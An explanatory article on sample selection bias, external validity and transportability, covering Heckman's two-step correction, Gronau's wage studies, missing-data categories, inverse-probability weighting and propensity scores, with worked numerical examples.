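# Sample selection bias, external validity and transportability in statistics and causal inference

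## What can differ between the data studied and the place where conclusions are used

Sample selection bias, external validity and transportability all concern applying conclusions from one set of people, places or records to another. Sample selection bias is the error that arises when the cases in the data are not a random draw from the population of interest. A causal finding has external validity if it also holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcome measures. Transportability is a narrower and more mathematical notion. A causal effect is transportable to a new population if one can compute it from experiments done elsewhere plus data from the new population.

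Participants in genome-wide association studies, which scan the genome for variants associated with a disease or trait, differ in ancestry from the world's population. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, 87.0% of participants were of European ancestry, compared with an estimated 9.0% of the world's people. For African ancestry, the figures were 1.1% and 15.5%. A finding that is correct for the participants can therefore fit most of the world's people poorly.

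Several fields have worked on such problems since the 1950s. They developed different tools and vocabularies, so we first need some shared notation.

### Samples, target populations and the selection indicator

The sample is the set of cases in the data. The target population is the set of people, places or cases to which somebody will apply the conclusion. The selection indicator, S, equals 1 if a case enters the data and 0 otherwise.

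For cases with measured characteristics x and outcome y, an analyst usually wants P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given x in the target population. The sample lets the analyst estimate P(y|x, S=1), the corresponding probability among cases that entered the sample (S=1). Whether the two probabilities are equal depends on how cases entered the sample.

In *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, a review for sociologists, Winship and Mare (1992) illustrate this with a study of schooling and income that includes only people earning less than $15,000. The ceiling excludes the best-paid people at every level of schooling, and it excludes more people at higher levels. Average income therefore rises more slowly with schooling in the sample than in the population, and the analyst underestimates the effect of schooling on income. If the study had instead excluded people with a lot of schooling,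 whatever they earned, average income at each remaining level would be the same as in the population, and the analyst could estimate the relationship correctly over that range.

Bayes' rule gives the general version:

P(y|x, S=1) = P(y|x) × P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|x)

The fraction at the end equals 1 if a case's chance of entering the data depends on x alone. If the chance also depends on y, the fraction differs from 1 for some outcomes and the sample is misleading. Suppose half the people with some characteristic x found work after a training course, and a survey reaches 90% of those who found work but only 30% of those who did not. Of every 100 such people, 45 with jobs and 15 without jobs answer, so the estimated success rate is 75% when the true rate is 50%. Sending out a hundred times as many questionnaires would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 75%.

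The people being studied often select themselves into or out of the data. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, gives the example of women's wages, which an economist can observe only for women who have taken a job. Analysts also select the sample, sometimes without much thought. Heckman's example is a study that follows married women's work over several years and keeps only the families that stayed together.

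### The two parts of a joint distribution

One can always split the joint distribution of characteristics and outcomes into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

The sample and the target population can differ in P(x) (how common each kind of case is), in P(y|x) (the distribution of outcomes for each kind), or in both.

In what machine learning researchers call covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(y|x), does not. Amos Storkey illustrates this with smoking in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Here x is a person's recent smoking habits and y is whether that person gets lung cancer within five years. A ban on smoking in public places changes the mix of habits, and so P(x), but it does not change the risk for someone whose own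 habits stay the same, so P(y|x) holds. A doctor can therefore keep using the old risk estimates for individual patients, although the total number of cancers will change with the mix of habits.

If the model is too simple, a change in P(x) can make its predictions worse even when P(y|x) stays the same. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship depends on where along the curve most of the data lie, and a line that fits light smokers well may fit heavy smokers badly.

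A change in P(y|x) is more serious. If manufacturers altered what goes into cigarettes, the same smoking habits would carry a different risk. Risk estimates from the old records would then be wrong at every level of smoking, and adjusting for the new mix of habits would not correct them.

The joint distribution can also be split as P(y) × P(x|y), which in some problems matches how the data are generated. Spam filtering is the usual example. Suppose a word appears in 40% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message containing that word has a 95% probability of being spam. If spam falls to a tenth of all mail and the word remains as common in each kind of mail, the probability drops to 69%. P(y|x) has changed even though P(x|y) has not. Both splits are mathematically correct, and an analyst cannot tell from one batch of data which factor will stay the same in the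 next. Storkey concludes that a model's good performance in the absence of a shift is no evidence that it will cope with one.

### Predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of an action

So far x has been something the analyst observes. Often x is also something a person could change, such as a drug or a training course, and this creates two different tasks. Prediction is estimating y from an observed x, while effect estimation is working out what y would become if somebody set x to a chosen value. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients. Patients on the drug die more often, which helps a hospital forecast deaths but could badly mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it. Bareinboim (2014), in the computer science dissertation *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, observed that machine learning work on mismatched training and test data had dealt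 almost entirely with prediction. Much of the older work in psychology and medicine concerned effects.

A potential outcome, written Yₓ, is the outcome a person would have if their treatment were x. If people either get the treatment or don't, each person has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it. The treatment's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Researchers can never observe both outcomes for the same person, so they mostly estimate average effects over groups.

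Confounding occurs when something affects both who gets the treatment and how people fare. In the drug example, the confounder is how sick the patient was before treatment.

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. The researcher makes the strong assumptions by leaving arrows out, because a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

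The do-operator distinguishes setting a treatment from observing it. P(y|x) is the distribution of outcomes among people who happen to have treatment x, while P(y|do(x)) is the distribution that would result if everyone were given treatment x. On the diagram, do(x) means erasing every arrow into the treatment and keeping the rest. A randomised trial erases those arrows in practice, because chance decides who gets which treatment. The average of Y under do(x) is the average potential outcome under x, written in different notation.

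*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines an effect as identified if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for the effect. Bareinboim's dissertation gives an example of an effect that is not identified. An unseen coin U lands 0 or 1, and X copies it. In one model, Y is always 0. In the other, Y is 1 when U and X differ and 0 otherwise. Because X copies U, they never differ, so both models produce the same observational data. But if X is forced to be 1, Y stays at 0 in the first model and becomes 1 half the time in the second. The effect of X on Y therefore can't be identified from any amount of observational data without some further assumption.

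A collider is a variable with two or more causes in the diagram. Looking only at cases where a collider takes a particular value can create an association between independent causes. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one of them is a tail. Given that report, the second coin must be tails if the first is heads, but is equally likely to be heads or tails if the first is tails.

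The selection indicator S can be a collider of this kind. If both the treatment and the outcome affect whether a person ends up in the data, then restricting the analysis to S=1 creates an association between them or distorts the existing one. This differs from confounding, which comes from a common cause of treatment and outcome. Random assignment removes confounding but, as Bareinboim stresses, not selection bias, because randomizing the treatment doesn't control who enters the data.

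Cinelli and Bareinboim (2019), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the dissertation, sort these problems by the leap that the analyst makes:

- from a sample to the distribution it came from, which is ordinary statistics
- from observing to experimenting, where confounding is the obstacle
- from the cases in a study to the general population, where selection is the obstacle
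- from one or more populations to a different one, which is transportability

Applying a conclusion beyond the data studied requires assumptions that justify that specific step. Showing that a trial was properly randomised supports a conclusion about the people in the trial, but doesn't establish whether other people resemble them.

### A correct trial and a wrong answer

Suppose a treatment raises a test score by 2 points in young people and by 10 points in old people. Researchers run a flawless randomised trial in which 80% of the participants are young. They want to advise a region where 30% of the people are young.

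| | Young | Old | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the treatment | 2 points | 10 points | |
| Make-up of the trial | 80% | 20% | 3.6 points |
| Make-up of the region | 30% | 70% | 7.6 points |

The average gain is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points in the trial but would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points in the region. If the treatment is worth paying for only when it adds at least 5 points, an official who relies on the trial average will wrongly reject it for the region.

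The trial has internal validity, meaning that it correctly estimates the effect among the people it studied, for whom the true average is 3.6. A larger trial with the same age mix would estimate the same 3.6 more precisely. The gap of 4 points is the difference in the share of old people (0.7 − 0.2) times the difference in effect between old and young (10 − 2), so it would vanish if the two age mixes were the same or if the effect were the same at all ages.

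The repair is easy if the researchers recorded age. They take the effect in each age group from the trial and the size of each age group from the region. Pearl and Bareinboim write this for a trial in Los Angeles and a target population in New York, with z for age and a star for quantities that belong to New York:

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) × P\*(z), summing over the values of z

The formula needs an experiment in only one of the two cities, but it assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both. Suppose that old people in the region gain only 5 points, perhaps because many of them already get something similar. The true average there is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, and the reweighted figure of 7.6 is further from the truth than the unadjusted 3.6. Researchers cannot detect this from the trial data, because nobody from the region took part.

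The arithmetic is the same whether the ages differ because the researchers recruited too many young people within the region or because they ran the trial in a place with a younger population. Pearl and Bareinboim treat the first case as sampling selection bias, caused by the study's design, and the second as a pre-existing difference between populations.

### A short chronology

- 1957: The psychologist Donald Campbell published an article on what makes experiments in social settings valid, separating internal from external validity. Campbell and Stanley (1966) developed the distinction in a guide to research design for education and the social sciences. The approach is to list the threats to each kind of validity and check a design against them.
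- 1974 to 1979: Labour economists, among them Reuben Gronau, H. Gregg Lewis and James Heckman, took up the problem of wages that are visible only for people who work. Their answer was to model the process of selection along with the outcome. Heckman's two-step estimator, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 1979, became the most widely used method.
- 1976: The statistician Donald Rubin treated the matter as one of missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that made the data go missing.
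- Around 1990: The economist Charles Manski proposed doing without assumptions that are hard to defend and reporting the range of answers that remains possible.
- 2000: The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied covariate shift and proposed importance weights, which count a training case more heavily if cases like it are commoner in the target population.
- From 2011: Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, both computer scientists, used selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with extra nodes marking where two populations may differ, to work out when an effect carries over. (They also label those nodes S, though the nodes are not the selection indicator.)
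- The 2010s: Researchers in machine learning and statistics developed invariance-based learning, which compares data from several settings and looks for relations that stay the same in all of them, in the hope that these will hold in a new setting too.

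## Modelling how the sample was selected

Labour economists in the 1970s modelled selection because people mostly enter or leave a dataset through choices, such as taking a job or dropping out of school, and economists already had theories of such choices. An analyst who can model how people choose can work out how their choices distort the sample and correct for the distortion. This requires assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody observed.

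### Wage offers that people turn down

The standard example is women's wages. Gronau (1973), in *Wage Comparisons*, pointed out that more than 95% of American men aged 25 to 55 were in the labour force, while the rate for married women almost never exceeded 55%. A survey of wages therefore covered nearly all the men but only about half of the women, and the women it missed were not a random sample.

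Gronau used a model of job search to explain who was missing. Each woman puts some value on her time at home and turns down any wage offer below a minimum, called her reservation wage, so a survey records only the wages that women accepted. Suppose employers offer women in two groups $1, $2 or $3 an hour with equal probability. If women in one group accept any offer, their average wage is $2. If women in the other group refuse $1 offers, perhaps because their husbands earn more, the average wage of those who work is $2.50. A researcher comparing the averages might conclude that employers discriminate, although they treat both groups identically.

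The same reasoning suggested that the wage gap between men and women was larger than it looked. Working women earned about two thirds as much per hour as men, but that figure left out the low offers that women had refused.

Two earlier economists had supplied parts of this idea. In 1951 Andrew Roy imagined a village where people could hunt rabbits or fish for trout, and chose whichever paid them better. The fishermen's earnings are then a poor guide to what the hunters would earn by fishing. In 1958 James Tobin studied household spending on durable goods, which is zero for many households in any given year. In his model, now called the Tobit model, each household has an underlying inclination to spend that can fall below zero, and the analyst sees its size only when it is positive. This single quantity determines both whether the household buys and how much it spends. Modelling wages required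 more flexibility, because whether a woman works depends on her reservation wage as well as on the wages she is offered.

Selection can also be part of what a researcher wants to explain. Winship and Mare describe their own research on young men who had left school, from the 1960s to the 1980s. Those who stay in school longer have better job prospects than those who drop out. As more young black men stayed on, a growing share of those outside school had poor prospects, which accounts for some of the growing gap in employment between young black and white men. Winship and Mare also report work by Charles Manski and David Wise on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Within a college, SAT scores barely predict who will graduate. But students choose where to apply, colleges choose whom to admit, and students choose among their offers. When Manski and Wise modelled these stages together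 with graduation, SAT scores strongly predicted who would graduate.

### The missing term in the regression

A selection model has one equation for the outcome and another for entry into the data:

y = xβ + u

S = 1 if zγ + v > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

The outcome y is the logarithm of the hourly wage that employers would offer a woman. The variables in x, such as schooling, affect that wage, and β gives their effects. The variables in z, which can include schooling as well as others such as the number of young children, affect whether she works, and γ gives their effects. The errors u and v stand for everything unmeasured, and both average zero in the whole population at all values of x and z.

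Among the women who work, the average is

E(y | x, z, S=1) = xβ + E(u | v > −zγ)

If u and v are unrelated, the last term is zero, and an ordinary regression on working women estimates β correctly. But some unmeasured traits, such as ambition, may both raise a woman's wage and make her more likely to work. Working women then have a higher average u than women overall. The difference is large where few women work, and small where nearly all do because the workers there are much like everyone else.

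The last term therefore varies from woman to woman, and it usually varies with x. A regression that omits it attributes its influence to the variables in x that are correlated with it. Heckman called sample selection bias a specification error because the analyst has left a relevant variable out of the equation. Barnow, Cain and Goldberger (1980), in *Issues in the Analysis of Selectivity Bias*, identified the same problem in evaluations of social programmes, where the omitted variable is whatever led people to take part.

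Sometimes the analyst can measure that variable. Barnow and colleagues give the example of Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children. Suppose it admits every child whose family income is below the poverty line and nobody else. Poor children may do worse on tests for many reasons, but a regression that includes family income still estimates the programme's effect without bias, provided it correctly models the relationship between income and test scores. Selection models are meant for cases where the analyst has no record of what determined entry.

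To calculate the missing term, Heckman assumed that u and v jointly follow a normal distribution. The analyst can set the variance of v to 1, because the data show only whether zγ + v is positive and so give no scale for it. Then u equals σv plus noise unrelated to v, where σ is the covariance of the two errors. The average of u among working women is σ times their average v, and for a normal distribution that average has a simple formula:

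E(v | v > −zγ) = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ) = λ

Here φ(zγ) is the height of the standard normal curve at zγ, and Φ(zγ) is the area to the left of that point, which equals the probability that the woman works. Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It falls towards zero as selection becomes more certain:

| Probability of entering the data | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
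| λ | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.06 |

The average log wage among working women is thus xβ + σλ.

Suppose that σ is 0.1, and take two groups of women with the same schooling and experience. Women without young children have a 0.8 probability of working, and women with young children have a 0.2 probability. Employers make both groups the same offers. Among those who work, the mothers' log wages will still be higher on average, by 0.1 × (1.40 − 0.35) = 0.105, or about 11%. In a regression on working women, young children would appear to raise their mothers' wages, although they affect only which mothers work. If σ were −0.1, the same regression would show a spurious wage penalty for motherhood of similar size.

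### The two-step estimator

The 1979 article by Heckman presented a way to estimate such a model with simple regression methods:

1. Using everyone, workers and non-workers, the analyst fits a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that assumes normal errors. It gives each woman a probability of working, and from that the analyst computes her λ.
2. Using only the women who work, the analyst regresses log wages on x and the estimated λ. The coefficient on λ estimates σ, and the other coefficients estimate β.

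In the example above, suppose the average log wage offer is 2.00 in both groups. Log wages then average 2.035 among working women without young children and 2.140 among working mothers. Dividing the difference in average log wages by the difference in λ gives 0.105 / 1.05 = 0.1, which is the correct σ. Subtracting σλ from either group's average gives 2.00, the correct average offer.

This calculation depends on the assumption that young children have no effect on wage offers. Without this assumption, the same two averages could also be explained by mothers really receiving offers 0.105 higher, with no selection bias. Surveying more women from the same two groups would not show which explanation is correct. The assumption that some variable affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome is called an exclusion restriction, and the two-step method depends heavily on it in practice.

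The main alternative was maximum likelihood, which estimates both equations together by finding the values that make the observed data most probable. It is more precise when the errors are jointly normal, but in the 1970s it was expensive. For a model of women's wages and working hours that Heckman estimated in 1976, maximum likelihood cost $700 and the simple estimates cost $15. The two-step method also assumes slightly less. Winship and Mare explain that v must be normal and the average of u must be a linear function of v, but u can otherwise have any distribution. The usual standard errors are wrong in the second step, partly because λ is itself estimated, so analysts have to use special formulas.

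### Two early applications

Gronau used a version of this calculation for grouped data, which he worked out with help from H. Gregg Lewis. He grouped 26,530 married women from the 1960 US census by race, age, education, number of young children and family income apart from the wife's earnings. He calculated λ for each group from the share of its women who were in the labour force, then regressed the groups' average log wages on λ and the other characteristics. The exclusion restriction was that a family's other income affects how a wife values her time but not what employers offer her.

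The correction changed the picture a good deal. This table gives wages relative to those of white women without young children, after Gronau adjusted for differences in age and education:

| | Average wage of working women | Estimated median wage offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White, no child under 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, one child under 6 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| White, two or more under 6 | 1.07 | 0.66 |
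| Non-white, no child under 6 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Working white mothers of two or more young children earned slightly more than childless women, but the estimated wage offers to all such mothers, working or not, were a third lower. The racial gap in wage offers was less than half the gap in observed wages, and Gronau thought estimates of discrimination needed major revisions as a result.

The racial result is weaker than it looks because the coefficient on λ was 0.36 for white women without young children but only 0.13 for non-white women, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A smaller coefficient means a smaller downward correction, so the estimated offers to non-white women stayed close to their observed wages, while those to white women fell sharply. If the coefficient were 0.36 for both groups, the ratio in the last row would be roughly 0.73 instead of 0.85. Gronau acknowledged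 that the assumptions were strong and called the results no more than an empirical exercise.

Heckman's 1976 application used data on 2,253 white married women from a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44. Of these, 701 had worked that year. In his probit model, one more child under six would lower a woman's probability of working from 31%, the sample average, to about 17%.

In the wage equation, the coefficient on λ was about 0.10, with a t-statistic of 1.5, so Heckman could not reject the hypothesis that selection made no difference. The estimated return to a year of schooling was about 7% with or without the correction. Heckman noted that Gronau, by contrast, had found significant selection bias.

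This is weak evidence that selection was unimportant. A coefficient of 0.10 is as large as the one in the worked example. Since λ averaged about 1.03 among the women who worked, the point estimate puts their wages roughly 11% above the average offer similar women would receive. With 701 wages, the survey was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. Heckman's data also included years of work experience, which the census data lacked, so some of what Gronau's method treated as unmeasured may have been experience.

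The two studies also relied on different exclusion restrictions. Heckman left young children out of the wage equation, along with the family's assets and the husband's wage. But Gronau had allowed young children to affect wage offers and had estimated that having two reduced the offers by a third. If that estimate is roughly right, young children affect wages directly, so Heckman could not validly use them to separate selection from wages.

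The results for working hours were worse. In Heckman's model, a woman's hours were proportional to the gap between her market wage and her reservation wage. The coefficient on λ in the hours equation therefore had to be positive, because it estimated a standard deviation divided by a positive number. The estimate was negative and statistically significant, which contradicted the model. Heckman later developed a more general model in which working has fixed costs in time and money, so that the decision to work and the choice of hours are less tightly linked.

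The selection model's failure was visible in the hours equation only because the theory dictated the sign. In the wage equation σ can be positive or negative, so a badly mistaken model could still give a plausible answer.

Mulligan and Rubinstein (2005), in *Selection, Investment, and Women's Relative Wages Since 1975*, applied a two-step correction to the same question, using US data from 1975 to 2001. Their estimates suggest that the selection of women into work changed from negative to positive, meaning that working women at first had lower wage potential than otherwise similar women who did not work, and later had higher potential. Such a change can narrow the measured pay gap between men and women even if employers' offers to women do not improve. The negative estimate for the 1970s is hard to reconcile with Gronau's positive ones for 1960, though the two studies differ in their data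 and controls. An analyst should not assume that the direction of selection in one decade holds in another.

### What the correction needs

The first step of the method requires some information about the missing cases. Economists call a sample censored if the analyst has the excluded people's characteristics but not their outcomes, and truncated if the excluded people do not appear in the data at all. An analyst with a survey of all married women can estimate who works, but one with only a company's payroll records cannot, and must take λ from another dataset or guess it. Heckman noted that the corrected results are then only as reliable as that λ.

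Even a censored sample can have gaps that the model does not cover. Heckman began with a survey of 5,083 women and, among other exclusions, dropped 177 who worked but whose wages were unknown. A model of the decision to work does not correct for the loss of these women.

The exclusion restriction is harder to satisfy. If x and z contain the same variables, the analyst can still estimate the model, because λ is a curved function of zγ while the effects of x are linear. But the curve is slight. As the probability of working rises from 31% to 50% to 69%, λ falls from 1.14 to 0.80 to 0.51. A straight line between the two ends would give 0.825 at the midpoint instead of 0.798. With σ at 0.1, this difference changes wages by less than 0.3%. The analyst would have to estimate selection bias from a difference this small, and the shape of the curve comes entirely from the assumed normal distribution.

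Winship and Mare conclude that the method usually needs at least one variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Such variables are scarce because most things that influence whether people work could also influence what they can earn. Even with a valid one, λ can be so closely correlated with x that the estimates are very imprecise. Precision improves when the first step includes strong predictors of who enters the data.

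Non-normal errors do not bias the coefficients in ordinary regression, but they can in selection models, because the analyst uses the assumed normal curve to infer the missing part of the distribution. *The Effect of and a Test for Misspecification in the Censored-Normal Model* (1979) reported that non-normal errors, or errors whose spread differs between cases, may cause bias as severe as that of an uncorrected regression.

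Arthur Goldberger examined the simplest possible case, estimating the mean of a population when part of the distribution is cut off. Winship and Mare report that the normality assumption caused substantial bias even when the true distribution was the logistic, which looks much like the normal but has slightly thicker tails. Arabmazar and Schmidt (1982), in *An Investigation of the Robustness of the Tobit Estimator to Non-Normality*, extended the calculations. According to Winship and Mare, the bias was

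- minimal when 75% of the sample was complete
- substantial for truncated samples, but not for censored ones, when 50% was complete
- substantial in almost all cases when less than 50% was complete.

Correcting with the wrong distribution could even give a worse estimate than taking the plain average of the observed cases and making no correction.

Only 31% of the women in Heckman's sample had wages, which puts the sample in the worst range. The comparison is loose because these calculations concern the Tobit model with no explanatory variables, estimated by maximum likelihood, and the two-step method makes weaker assumptions. As of 1992, Winship and Mare knew of no empirical work that had directly tested the two-step method's sensitivity in a standard selection model. The closest work was Robert LaLonde's comparison of related methods with a randomised experiment, from which they judged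 that Heckman's method was no panacea.

Small samples are a problem even when every assumption holds. Ross Stolzenberg and Daniel Relles found in 1990 that, with 50 cases, the two-step method may be no more accurate on average than ordinary regression. Correcting for the bias adds random error because λ is an imprecise estimate, and in a small sample this error can outweigh the reduction in bias.

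### Replacing the normal curve

Econometricians responded to these results by trying to keep the model of selection without assuming normally distributed errors. In *Symmetrically Trimmed Least Squares Estimation for Tobit Models*, Powell cites the work of Goldberger and of Arabmazar and Schmidt as grounds for a new estimator that assumes only that the errors are symmetric, a much weaker assumption than normality. In a Tobit model, the cut-off at zero removes only the lower tail of the errors. Powell's method restores the symmetry by trimming the upper tail by the same amount, then fits an ordinary regression.

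Arellano and Bover (1986) made a smaller change, replacing the normal distribution with a mixture of several normals. A mixture can have thicker tails than a single normal, so it can allow for more extreme cases. An analyst can also test whether a single normal is adequate, because it is a special case of the mixture.

For models with a separate selection equation, the newer methods replace both steps. Instead of fitting a probit, the analyst can estimate the chance of selection directly from the data. With schooling as the only predictor, the estimate is the share of people who work at each level of schooling. If the predictors are continuous, the analyst averages over people with similar values and gives the closest ones the most weight.

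Powell also found a way to carry out the second step without knowing the formula for λ. Take two women, i and j, who both work and who had the same probability of working. Whatever the shape of the error distribution, the selection term is the same for both, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one wage from the other:

yᵢ − yⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)β + noise

In practice few pairs match exactly, so the method uses all pairs and gives more weight to those whose probabilities are close.

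The subtraction removes anything that is the same for both women, including the intercept of the wage equation. Without the intercept, the analyst cannot recover the average wage offer, which is a serious loss for anyone who wants to know what the missing women would have earned. The method also cannot use the curvature of λ as a substitute for an exclusion restriction. If schooling were the only variable in both equations, two women with the same probability of working would normally have the same schooling, and the analyst could not learn the effect of schooling by comparing them. The analyst needs something else, such as differences in family circumstances, that gives women with different amounts of schooling the same chance of working.

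Winship and Mare compare the results researchers got by applying several of these estimators to Thomas Mroz's 1987 model of the hours that married women work. Methods that kept the probit and relaxed only the second step gave estimates generally similar to Heckman's, with slightly larger standard errors. But much of the normal model's apparent precision had come from its distributional assumptions. When researchers dropped these from both steps, some coefficients changed markedly, and the standard errors became so large that the data were consistent with a very wide range of answers.

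If the same people appear in the data repeatedly, the analyst can also subtract each person's own average from their data. This removes selection bias caused by unmeasured traits that never change, such as a lasting taste for work. It does not remove bias caused by traits that change over time, such as when a woman leaves her job because her wage prospects have just worsened.

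## Assuming that selection depends only on what was measured

Labour economists expected unmeasured traits such as ambition to affect both who enters the data and how they fare, so they built models of those traits. Most statisticians who worked on surveys and missing data began with a more convenient assumption, which they call ignorability. Under ignorability, once the analyst has taken the measured variables x into account, being in the sample tells nothing more about the outcome y:

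P(S=1 | x, y) = P(S=1 | x)

An analyst who accepts this assumption needs neither a normality assumption nor an exclusion restriction, but the measured variables x must capture everything that links selection to the outcome.

### Three ways for data to go missing

Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that most articles on missing values assumed the values were "missing at random" and ignored whatever had caused the gaps. His 1976 article worked out when that is justified. Statisticians now sort missing data into three categories, which Stef van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, illustrates with a weighing scale:

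- Missing completely at random: every value has the same chance of being missing. The scale's batteries run out, and some weights go unrecorded through bad luck.
- Missing at random: the chance depends only on data the researcher has. The scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but the researcher noted the surface each time, and on any given surface the failures are pure luck.
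- Missing not at random: the chance depends on something the researcher does not have. The scale fails more often when the object is heavy.

"Missing at random" is a misleading name because data can satisfy the condition and still give a wrong average. Suppose 100 objects on a hard surface weigh 10 kg each and 100 objects on a soft surface weigh 20 kg each. The scale records every object on the hard surface and half of those on the soft one. The 150 recorded weights average 13.3 kg, but the true average is 15 kg. To get the right answer, the researcher has to average the weights for each surface separately and then combine the two averages in the correct proportions.

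### When the missingness process drops out

In a likelihood analysis, the researcher compares parameter values by how probable they make the data. Let θ be the parameters of interest, such as the average weight on each surface, and φ the parameters of the missingness process, such as the scale's failure rates. Write yₒ for the observed values, yₘ for the missing ones and r for the pattern of gaps. The full likelihood is

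L(θ, φ) = Σ f(yₒ, yₘ | θ) × g(r | yₒ, yₘ, φ), summing over all possible values of yₘ

If the data are missing at random, g is the same whatever the missing values are. The researcher can therefore take it outside the sum:

L(θ, φ) = g(r | yₒ, φ) × f(yₒ | θ)

The first factor does not contain θ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate θ by the same amount and cannot change their ranking. The researcher can drop it and work with f(yₒ | θ) alone.

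This argument also requires θ and φ to be "distinct", meaning that knowing one would not narrow down the other. If the same unknown number governed how often machines break and how often their records go missing, the gaps would be evidence about breakages, and an analyst who ignored them would lose information. In a Bayesian analysis, θ and φ must be independent in the prior distribution. Rubin showed that missing at random and distinct parameters are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct likelihood or Bayesian inferences.

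Confidence intervals and significance tests require a stronger assumption, because they concern datasets that could have arisen as well as the one that did. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that statisticians had been using the term for two conditions. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors required the condition to hold for every pattern that might have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed in print over a dataset that happened to have no gaps. Heitjan called it missing at random, but Diggle did not, because the chance of recording a value depended on the value itself. The usual confidence intervals based on maximum likelihood require the stricter of the two conditions. Frequentist methods in general are guaranteed to be valid only if values are missing completely at random.

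Seaman and colleagues also point out that ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the model the analyst assumes for why data are missing. The real process is usually unknown and may not fit that model.

### Counting each case by its chance of selection

Survey statisticians used the same assumption differently. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson considered samples in which some cases are more likely to be included than others, with known probabilities. They weighted each sampled case by one over its probability of inclusion, so a case with a one-in-four chance counts as four. A case with outcome y and probability π contributes y/π if it is included and nothing if it is not, which averages out to y. On average, the weighted total therefore equals the population total. In the scale example, each recorded object on the soft surface counts twice, which restores the average of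 15 kg.

Known probabilities can correct even for selection on the outcome. In the earlier survey of a training course, 45 people with jobs replied, a 90% response rate, and 15 people without jobs replied, a 30% rate. Dividing each count by its response rate gives 50 and 50, the true split. In practice the analyst would not know those two rates. Ignorability matters because it lets the analyst estimate the probabilities from x alone.

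Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, applied weights to samples that researchers deliberately select by outcome. For a study of why some commuters take the bus, interviewing riders on buses is cheaper than looking for them house by house. Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, notes that such sampling also guarantees enough observations of a rare choice. Each person's weight is the share of the population that makes that person's choice, divided by the share of the sample that does.

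Suppose 5% of commuters take the bus and the rest drive, and researchers interview 500 of each. The weights are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for bus riders and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for drivers. If 300 of the riders and 100 of the drivers live near a bus stop, then 75% of the people near a stop in the raw data take the bus. Weighting gives the correct figure, 30/(30 + 190), or about 14%. Amemiya explains in *Advanced Econometrics* that without the weights, the usual maximum likelihood estimate does not converge to the true value unless the sample shares happen to match the population's.

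This method replaces ignorability with outside knowledge of how many people make each choice. The sampling in Manski and Lerman's problem changes P(y) and leaves P(x|y) alone, as in the example of spam filtering. That makes the problem closer to the mirror image of covariate shift, although Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, describe it as a simplified version of covariate shift.

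### The propensity score

When researchers estimate the effect of a treatment, each person's outcome under the treatment they did not get is missing. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, therefore treated causal inference as a missing data problem. Selection here refers to who gets the treatment. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a person with characteristics x gets it.

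They call treatment assignment strongly ignorable if it meets two conditions:

- among people with the same x, who gets the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes Y₁ and Y₀
- e(x) is above 0 and below 1 for everyone, so that each kind of person could have ended up in either group.

If both conditions hold, the researcher can compare people with the same score instead of matching them on every characteristic. This helps because 20 yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations, far too many to match one by one. Suppose 100 young smokers and 200 older non-smokers all have a 30% chance of treatment. On average, 30 of the smokers and 60 of the non-smokers get it, while 70 and 140 do not. Young smokers then make up a third of both the treated and the untreated, so the comparison is fair even though the researcher looked only at the score.

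Rosenbaum and Rubin used the propensity score to match people, sort them into groups and adjust regressions. Other researchers use it for Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which gives each treated person a weight of 1/e(x) and each untreated person a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)).

In a randomised trial the researchers set the score themselves. Outside trials they have to estimate it, and Rosenbaum and Rubin acknowledge that the first condition is then usually not known to hold. In a later article, *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) stress that the score does not involve any outcome variables. This lets researchers settle on a comparison before they look at the outcomes, but it also means that two groups can match perfectly on the score and still differ in some unmeasured way that affects the outcome.

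### Covariate shift from the same assumption

Ignorability implies covariate shift. If S is independent of Y given X, then by the version of Bayes' rule given earlier, P(y|x) is the same in the sample as in the target population, and only P(x) can differ.

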